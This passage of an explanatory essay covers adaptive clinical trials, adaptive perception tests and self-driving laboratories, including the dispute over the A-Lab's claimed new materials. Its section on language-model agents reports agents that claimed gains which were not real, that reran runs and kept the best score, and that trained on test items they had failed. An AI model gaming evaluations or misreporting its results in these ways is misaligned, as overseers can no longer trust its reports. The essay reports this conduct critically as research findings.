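Adaptive assignment also mixes up the effect of a treatment with the effect of time. Suppose a new drug is no better than standard care, and recovery rates rise from 40% in the first half of a trial to 60% in the second because hospitals improve. The first 100 patients are split evenly between the two treatments. The drug does better by luck, so 80 of the next 100 patients receive it. At those recovery rates, we would expect 68 of the 130 drug patients to recover (52%), against 32 of the 70 on standard care (46%).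 The drug appears better because a larger share of its patients enrolled in the second half.

Comparing patients within each half removes the error. Robertson and colleagues describe several versions of this, including adding a term for time to a statistical model and running a *re-randomization test*. The test keeps every outcome fixed, reruns the assignment procedure thousands of times, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed. Trials that use these methods usually need more patients to detect the same effect.

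The effect of a trend on false positives depends on the assignment rule. Robertson and colleagues report simulations with 100 patients in which the recovery rate rose by up to 24 percentage points. The rule that most strongly favored patients' benefit gave false positives in 5% of trials without a trend and almost 25% with the steepest trend. With a dampened version of Thompson sampling, the false positive rate rose from 9% to almost 15%. With the rule designed to preserve power, it stayed close to 5% for all trends. A 24-point trend is large for a short trial but plausible in an epidemic or a trial that runs for years.

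### The 1985 trial in newborns

The best-known adaptive trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns with failing lungs. Robert Bartlett's group at the University of Michigan chose each baby's treatment by drawing a ball from an imaginary urn, which started with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. The group put each drawn ball back, and added another for the same treatment if the baby survived or for the other treatment if the baby died.

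The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got standard care and died. The third then had a 3 in 4 chance of ECMO, and by the tenth the chance had risen to 10 in 11. The third through tenth babies all got ECMO and lived. Randomization ended there, and two more babies received ECMO and survived. In total, all eleven babies on ECMO survived, and the one baby on standard care died.

Defenders could point out that the rule worked as intended, since only one baby got the worse treatment. Critics replied that a comparison with one patient proves little. If one of the twelve babies was going to die under either treatment, there was a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that it was the one on standard care, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Pediatric ECMO Research* reports that doctors also disputed how the trial obtained consent.

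The 1985 trial favored ECMO but provided too little evidence to settle the matter, so a second trial followed in Boston. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of 29 babies on ECMO survived, against six of ten on standard care. Four more babies died on standard care in this second trial, which a more balanced first one might have made unnecessary. A later review of four trials with 244 newborns supported the 1985 result, finding survival of 77% with ECMO and 44% without.

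Robertson and colleagues write that the dispute discouraged adaptive trials for about twenty years, and they object to judging every method by this one. Their objection is fair for rules that protect the comparison group, but not for Thompson sampling, which would have been even more lopsided on the same results, giving the third baby an 83% chance of ECMO and the tenth a 98% chance. Later trials usually begin with a period of equal randomization or guarantee standard care to a minimum share of patients.

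### Breast cancer and intensive care

I-SPY 2 tests new drugs on women with fast-growing breast tumors before surgery. It sorts patients into eight subtypes by hormone receptors, the protein HER2 and a gene test. About a fifth get standard chemotherapy. The others are more likely to get drugs that have more often left no invasive cancer at surgery in their subtype. A drug leaves the trial as a success when the model estimates at least an 85% chance that it would succeed in a 300-patient trial in some group of subtypes, and as a failure when that chance is below 10% in every group.

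In 2016 Rugo and colleagues compared veliparib plus carboplatin, given to 72 patients, with standard chemotherapy, given to 44. Among patients whose tumors had neither hormone receptors nor HER2, the model estimated that the combination cleared the cancer in 51%, compared with 26% on standard chemotherapy. The 95% ranges overlapped (36 to 66% and 9 to 43%), but the predicted chance of success in a larger trial was 88%.

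Results from the larger trial, with 634 patients, came out in 2018. Veliparib and carboplatin together cleared the cancer in 53% of patients and standard chemotherapy alone in 31%, so the prediction was correct. But carboplatin without veliparib did just as well, at 58%. I-SPY 2 had no group that received carboplatin without veliparib, so adaptive assignment could not have shown that veliparib added nothing.

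REMAP-CAP, a trial in intensive care units, began by studying severe pneumonia and added COVID-19 in 2020. It tests several kinds of treatment at once, so one patient can provide data on both steroids and antibiotics. The trial has no fixed sample size. Its model updates at regular intervals, and a result is announced when the probability that a treatment works passes 99%.

In 2021 its investigators reported on two drugs that calm the immune system. Of the patients on standard care, 36% died in hospital, compared with 28% on tocilizumab and 22% on sarilumab. The probability that tocilizumab was better than standard care was above 99.9%. There were 353 patients on tocilizumab, 48 on sarilumab and 402 on standard care, so a shift of patients towards the better drugs can't have contributed much to the early answer, which came mainly from frequent analyses and a stopping rule. Robertson and colleagues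 similarly consider the main feature of I-SPY 2 to be the way drugs enter and leave the trial.

### Two treatments or many

With two treatments, shifting patients toward one usually makes the trial less able to detect a difference, because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. In the simulations above, Thompson sampling split 200 patients about 147 to 53 on average. With recovery rates of 25% and 35%, that split gives the same precision as an even split of 162 patients. The actual loss of precision is larger, because many trials end up with a far more uneven split than the average.

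An uneven split can have more power than an even one, because power is highest when the treatment with the more variable outcomes gets more patients. Outcomes vary most when the recovery rate is near 50%, so with rates of 90% and 60%, the most powerful design would give 62% of patients the worse treatment, which few patients would agree to. A compromise known since 2001 fixes the power and minimizes the number of failures. It gives 54% of patients the better treatment when the rates are 25% and 35%. This is the power-preserving method in the table, which gained one recovery per 200 patients.

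Adaptive trials can gain more when they compare many treatments. Suppose a trial has 250 patients, four drugs and standard care. An equal split puts 50 in each group. If three drugs are clearly failing halfway through, the last 125 patients can go to the remaining drug and standard care, which brings those two groups to about 87 each. An equal split would need about 437 patients to compare those two treatments as precisely. Standard care has to keep its share because the trial needs a large group to compare the best drug with.

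The benefit of adaptive assignment depends on one drug standing out early. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which only one drug worked and adaptive assignment had more power than dropping failed drugs at set times. In other simulations they cite, with five groups, adaptive assignment was much less likely than equal randomization to select the better drugs. Adaptation is impossible if outcomes take longer to appear than recruitment lasts.

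The statisticians disagree partly because they put different patients first. Donald Berry has argued that the goal is to treat patients in the trial better, and that learning efficiently is a "happy side effect". Peter Thall advises anyone offered the method for a comparative trial to "Just Say No". Michael Proschan and Scott Evans also discourage it, mainly because of time trends and the difficulty of the analysis.

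The choice of design depends heavily on the number of future patients. In the simulation, Thompson sampling gained five recoveries over 200 patients. If 10,000 later patients will get whichever treatment wins, choosing the worse one would lose 1,000 recoveries, so reducing the chance of choosing correctly by only half a percentage point cancels the gain. For a common disease, this is a strong argument for the design most likely to identify the better treatment. The argument is much weaker for a rare disease, because most of the patients who will ever benefit may be in the trial.

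### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators accept adaptive trials but are wary of this kind. The main guideline is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers the late trials used to decide whether a drug works, and recommends that sponsors justify any adaptation and keep the number of adaptations small.

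The draft acknowledges that response-adaptive randomization may reduce the number of participants who get an inferior treatment. The main risk it identifies is false positives from time trends. It also warns that a drug with a slightly weaker effect but fewer side effects may get too few patients to be judged fairly. It discourages deterministic rules, such as repeating a treatment after every success, because doctors could guess the next assignment.

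The draft suggests changing the assignment probabilities only once or a few times, and analyzing each stage separately. The sponsor fixes the weights in advance. With equal weights, the combined score for two stages is

- *Z* = (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂) / √2

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the standardized differences between the treatments within each stage. If the drug does nothing, each of these follows a standard bell curve whatever split the second stage used, so the rate of false positives stays where the sponsor set it. In the earlier example, the better hospital care of the second half would no longer favor the drug.

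The FDA marks the document as a draft not for implementation, and existing regional rules stay in force until a final version replaces them. The ICH adopted a different guideline as final at its June 2026 meeting, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies have objected that the draft guideline demands more justification for adaptive designs than for ordinary ones. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials, argues that the draft wrongly implies that adaptive trials yield less information. The firm has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that a fair comparison is between a well-planned adaptive trial and a well-planned fixed one.

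### Tests that adapt to one person

In vision science and psychology, participants have little to gain or lose from the next question, so the experimenter can choose it purely to learn. A typical aim is to find a person's *threshold*, the faintest flash they can reliably see. The traditional test fixes a set of brightness levels in advance and shows each one many times. The experimenter learns little from most of those flashes, because nearly everyone sees the bright ones and misses the faint ones.

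QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, keeps a probability for every possible threshold. It shows the next flash at the most probable one, updates on the answer, and repeats. Suppose the chance of seeing a flash of brightness *x* is 1/(1 + exp(*θ* − *x*)), where *θ* is the threshold. The information that one flash gives about *θ* is then

- (chance of seeing it) × (chance of missing it)

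This is 0.25 at the threshold. A fixed test with nine levels, two units apart and centered on the threshold, averages 0.056 per flash, so it needs about 4.5 times as many flashes for the same precision. With only the middle five levels, it needs 2.5 times as many. QUEST therefore saves the most flashes when the experimenter knows least about the person beforehand. In practice it saves somewhat fewer, because it needs its first flashes to find the threshold.

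Later methods measure several things at once by choosing the question with the highest expected information gain. In 2010, Lesmes and colleagues used this approach to measure how a person's sensitivity to contrast changes with the fineness of a pattern. Their test took 100 trials, or about ten minutes, because an answer about one pattern also provides information about the others.

Psychologists call the general approach *adaptive design optimization*. Jay Myung, Mark Pitt and colleagues developed it to distinguish between rival theories of memory and choice. Some of the software that invents psychological theories chooses its experiments the same way. The approach can also measure individuals. In 2020, Ahn and colleagues used it to estimate how steeply people discount the future, by asking them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Estimates from repeated tests correlated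 at 0.95 or higher after 10 to 20 questions, which took under two minutes. The method was three to eight times as efficient as a *staircase*, which raises or lowers the offer by a fixed rule after each answer. A staircase already adapts, so it is harder to beat than a fixed list of questions.

These savings depend on the assumed curve. QUEST treats the steepness of the curve as known, and if a person blinks and misses a bright flash early on, it can set the next several flashes at the wrong level. People also tire or improve with practice, so their responses can change over the session. A few easy flashes at random moments take little time and show whether the person is still paying attention.

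## Self-driving laboratories in practice

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A campaign can fail in four ways. The algorithm may choose a useless experiment. The robots may run a different experiment from the one it chose, for instance because an ingredient evaporated in the furnace. The instrument may give the same reading for two different outcomes. Finally, the software may draw the wrong conclusion from a good reading.

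Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, divide failures in a similar way. They warn that a laboratory can't use a single score to identify which part to repair, because a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower it. A laboratory that tunes itself to such a score can get faster without producing better evidence.

### How the A-Lab planned its syntheses

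The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. It kept compounds that were calculated to be stable or nearly so and were labeled "theoretical", meaning they had no entry in the main catalog of measured crystals. It then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in synthesis records extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 would be stable in air, and the team picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

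For each target, the laboratory went through these steps:

1. A language model trained on published syntheses looked for known materials similar to the target and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes.
3. Software estimated which compounds the product contained and in what proportions.
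4. If the target made up less than half of the product, an active-learning algorithm proposed another recipe. It continued until the target passed one half or the recipes ran out.

The algorithm in step 4 used chemical rules instead of a Gaussian process. It assumed that solids react two at a time, and it avoided intermediate compounds that release little energy when they turn into the target, because that last reaction would be slow. One route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two phosphates as intermediates, and the last step released only 8 meV (millielectronvolts) per atom. The algorithm switched to ingredients that form a different intermediate, which raised the energy released in the last step to 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also recorded which pairs of compounds react and what they form, so it could skip recipes with predictable outcomes.

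The laboratory tried 355 recipes, and by its own analysis 37% of them produced the target. Recipes from published syntheses accounted for 35 of the 41 successes. The algorithm improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

### How it read the X-ray patterns

X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random. Each version picked one compound, and the software reported the most common pick, with the share of versions that picked it as the confidence. The network could pick only compounds it was trained on, so even if all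 100 versions agreed, they could not rule out a compound outside that set.

A second program then performed *Rietveld refinement*, adjusting quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the proportions of the compounds until a calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. If the match was poor, people took over the analysis.

### The objections

Within days of the A-Lab paper's publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with its X-ray analysis on social media and in a letter to *Nature*. In some cases, he told VentureBeat (*AI meets materials science*), the calculated patterns looked nothing like the measured ones. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded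 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection concerns *compositional disorder*. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt crystal. Disorder is common in real compounds but hard to calculate, and the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. It can therefore list an ordered version of a compound as "theoretical" when chemists have long known the compound in disordered form.

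Leeman and colleagues looked for four problems in the 36 products that contained more than half of the target. The team had remade two of these products by hand.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the predicted order exists, and a known disordered version does | 24 |
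| The identification is right, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Only one product, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of these problems. Szymanski and colleagues had used it to show how the algorithm improves a recipe.

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how a chemist can check such a claim. The predicted ordered crystal would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which is 26% of the way and close to what a disordered mixture would give, since a quarter of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are nickel. The product, one of the two that the team had remade by hand, was very probably an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists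 had studied for years.

For other products, the X-ray measurement could not have settled the question. One target contained tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered target and the known disordered compound give nearly the same pattern. As a test of order, the measurement yields almost no information, like test C of the old catalyst. Choosing better recipes cannot help, because every recipe ends in the same measurement.

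Leeman and colleagues trace these mistakes to a habit of looking only for confirmation. They argue that before announcing a new material, a chemist should test whether a known one, or a mixture of known ones, explains the data equally well. They reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs and did not present their fits as final, but the missing peak and the crystal size do not depend on fine details of the fit.

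Susan Latturner, an independent solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach deserved high-level publication. But she pointed out that many of the products had identical patterns, as one would expect from variants of a single compound, and concluded that a knowledgeable person still has to work out what was made.

### The reply and the correction

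Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data showing that the samples contained the right ingredients. These data could not answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same proportions. Ceder agreed that a person could do "a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

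Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the paper in January 2026, more than two years after it was published. In *Author Correction*, they say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. That explains only part of the 2023 text, which also stated that, to the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had not been reported before. The word "novel" no longer appears in the title.

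The team also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The team dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, it confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The success rate is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, down from 71%.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, point out that the 36 include partly disordered versions of the targets. That explains much of the difference between the correction and the critique. The laboratory made most of its targets if disordered versions count, but the evidence supports few of the successes if only the predicted ordered crystals do. The critics were right about novelty. The two sides still disagree about the quality of the fits, since Leeman and colleagues found 18 very poor ones.

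Di Gianluca and colleagues then tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together in an electric arc. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another that a database lists as stable | 6 |
| A different structure at the right composition | 2 |
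| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Three of the 34 met the strict standard. The targets were metallic compounds, so the result is little guide to how often the A-Lab's oxides and phosphates would succeed, but disorder was again a leading cause of failure. The novelty filter also let through known compounds. One target, YSnCu, was in the catalog of measured crystals, yet the Materials Project labeled it "theoretical". Only a later, more thorough literature search found earlier reports of it and of two other compounds that formed. Similarly, a generative model had proposed TaCr₂O₆ as new, although chemists had made its disordered form in 1971.

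A quick check before the experiment would have caught many of the disordered products. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. The estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions, and 20% or less for all three successes. But a low estimate doesn't mean that the compound will form, since several targets that broke up into other compounds also had low estimates.

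So the A-Lab did well at choosing recipes and less well at choosing targets, and the interpretation hid the second problem.

### When the apparatus fails

Many equipment failures are easy to notice. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the line at the A-Lab at night. An alert wakes a graduate student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Such a failure delays the work by a few hours.

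Failures that don't stop the line are worse, because the algorithm learns from the bad data. In the contact-angle campaign described earlier, the program recorded failed measurements as very poor results and steered away from good mixtures. At the A-Lab, every attempt at CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed because the phosphate ingredients evaporated before they could react. The robots had weighed the right amounts, but the mixture in the furnace no longer matched the recipe. An algorithm without that information could conclude that the target is impossible to make.

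Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) reports that robots in most of these laboratories have no real-time error detection. The module adds a camera and an AI model that inspects each step and lets the robot correct errors. A camera can detect a misplaced vial but not vapor leaving a closed furnace, so a laboratory would still have to weigh or analyze samples after heating.

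### Results with a physical check

Xu and colleagues classify 28 systems, 26 of them physical, by whether their results have been confirmed by a different kind of measurement, by repeating the test, by both, or by neither so far. This distinction is also useful for judging the successes.

In 2020, Peter Attia and colleagues searched 224 ten-minute charging schedules for those that made a battery last longest. Running one cell to the end of its life takes many weeks, so a model predicted the lifetime from the early charging cycles, and Bayesian optimization chose the next schedules to test. The search took 16 days, compared with an estimated 500 or more to test every schedule in full. The team then ran new cells to the end of their lives, which is a strong check because the search had relied on predicted lifetimes.

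In 2024, Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues described a search for organic materials that amplify laser light, in which one planning program coordinated five laboratories around the world. The search found 21 new materials that performed among the best known. The researchers made more of the most promising one and confirmed its performance in a thin-film device, a different test from the one that guided the search. New molecular compounds are also easier to identify than new inorganic solids. As Latturner pointed out, changing the formula of a molecular compound usually changes its crystal completely, whereas in an inorganic solid the change can be nearly invisible.

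The third success comes from Ross King's group, which built the robot that once competed with graduate students on yeast genes. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) announces a system that combines language models and automated logical reasoning with Eve, a robot built for drug discovery. The system proposes hypotheses about baker's yeast, recommends experiments to test them, evaluates the results and updates its knowledge. The underlying study, by Daniel Brunnsåker and colleagues, reports for example that glutamate strengthens the growth-slowing effect of spermine. The evidence comes from growth and chemical measurements on real yeast. King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova say that people are still needed to set priorities and interpret the wider meaning of the results.

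In all three cases, the team that built the system also checked its results. These checks protect against a bad prediction or a lucky reading, but less well against a mistake the whole team shares, such as the A-Lab's neglect of disorder.

### Agents that misjudge their own results

A language-model agent that runs experiments on a computer still has to judge whether each result is an improvement. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, studied the logs of 119 such runs. They could compare the agents' judgments with the logged results in two tasks. In one, agents tried to train a small language model faster than the existing record, and in the other, they improved the design of computer chips.

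| Agent's verdict on the experiment | Really beat the run's best so far (training speed) | Really beat the run's best so far (chip design) | Later experiment built on it (training speed) | Later experiment built on it (chip design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the training task, most of the gains the agents claimed were not real, and the agents built on nearly all of them. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 started from a gain that did not exist. The agents' verdicts on their results were still somewhat informative on this task, since a claimed gain was far more likely to be real than a result the agent had dismissed, but they were almost uninformative on the chip task.

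Shi and colleagues attribute the results on the training task to noise. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. Noise like this quickly produces false gains. Suppose a chemist has a recipe that yields 80% and tries 20 changes, of which two raise the yield by 3 points and the rest have no effect. Repeat runs differ by about 3 points, and the chemist compares one run of each change with one run of the old recipe.

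- A useless change gives the higher reading half the time, so 18 of them produce 9 false gains.
- A useful change gives the higher reading 76% of the time, so two of them produce 1.5 real gains.

Only about 14% of the apparent gains are real. The chemist will then base the next round of experiments on the false ones, and better acquisition functions won't help, because the error is in judging which results are gains.

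Some agents exploited the noise. On a third task, improving a small language model within ten hours, GPT models occasionally reran one recipe with different random starting points and kept the best score. The agent in the dye-mixing testbed similarly planned how to get a lucky reading. A score chosen this way tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

### Safeguards and what they cost

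The most direct way to reduce false gains is to repeat runs, and smaller gains require more repeats. To detect a real 3-point gain 90% of the time, while accepting a useless change only 5% of the time, the chemist needs about 17 runs of each recipe. A 6-point gain needs only about four, because doubling the gain cuts the required number of runs to a quarter.

The chemist can save runs by repeating only the changes that looked good the first time. In the example, about ten changes did, and running each of them and the old recipe 17 more times would take nearly 200 runs after the first 21. Repeating everything would take more than 350. With the selective repeats, about three quarters of the gains that appear again would be real, but the two rounds together would miss about a third of the useful changes. The second comparison must leave out the first readings, because the chemist selected them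 for being high.

Control samples help detect drift in the instruments. Suppose every tenth run is a recipe known to yield 80%, and the chemist investigates whenever the measured yield is more than 6 points off. About one control in 22 will raise a false alarm. The first control after a sudden 10-point error will catch it 91% of the time. Each control has only a 16% chance of catching a 3-point drift, so a drift of that size would go undetected for about 60 runs on average.

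The A-Lab needed a control for the interpretation of its data, since its instruments were working and an ordinary control would not have helped. For example, it could have given the software the pattern of a known disordered compound and checked whether the software reported the ordered target. The pattern can be simulated, so this test takes only computing time, but somebody has to think of disorder first. Di Gianluca and colleagues fitted both ordered and disordered models to their data, and say that powder X-ray patterns cannot show whether a compound is ordered unless both are fitted.

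A second kind of measurement helps if it can distinguish between explanations that the first cannot. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes mobile robots in a chemistry laboratory that combine two independent measurements before deciding on the next step. According to a *Peer Review File* on that work, these are nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how a molecule's atoms are connected, and mass spectrometry, which shows how heavy it is. This requires another instrument and more time per sample. Adding elemental analysis to the A-Lab's X-ray measurements would have shown whether the right elements were present, but not whether their atoms were arranged in an ordered structure.

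Held-out checks apply the same idea to scores. The agent tunes on one set of test items and reports its result on another that it has never seen. This leaves fewer items for tuning, and it works only if the agent can't access the second set. On the third task, two models often wrote training data from the test items they had failed, which made the test useless.

A stopping rule determines when a campaign has enough evidence, and a lax rule can undermine the interpretation of its results. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once it made up half of the product. Leeman and colleagues call this standard anomalous in solid-state chemistry, where the best way to measure a new compound's composition accurately is to make a nearly pure sample. Higher purity can take much longer to reach. Di Gianluca and colleagues heated their three new compounds for a week to get them above 90% purity, whereas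 the A-Lab heated its samples for four hours.

A rule can also stop an agent from spending too long on one idea. In the chip-design task, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the experiments but brought only 10% of the real gains. Limiting each idea to three attempts would have freed a third of the budget. But the agents also quit too soon. Half of the runs used less than a fifth of their allotted time, and in every chip task the best run stopped later than the worst.

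Human sign-off is the slowest safeguard. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day in 2023, and according to Sisson it now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If an expert needed two hours to check one X-ray pattern, checking every pattern would have taken 42 hours of work a day. Checking only the claimed successes, which averaged 2.4 a day, would have taken about five hours, but the expert could have missed a compound that the software had overlooked.

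The expert should also be someone who did not build the system. For the A-Lab, outsiders did this job after publication, which was possible only because the team had published the measured patterns along with its conclusions.
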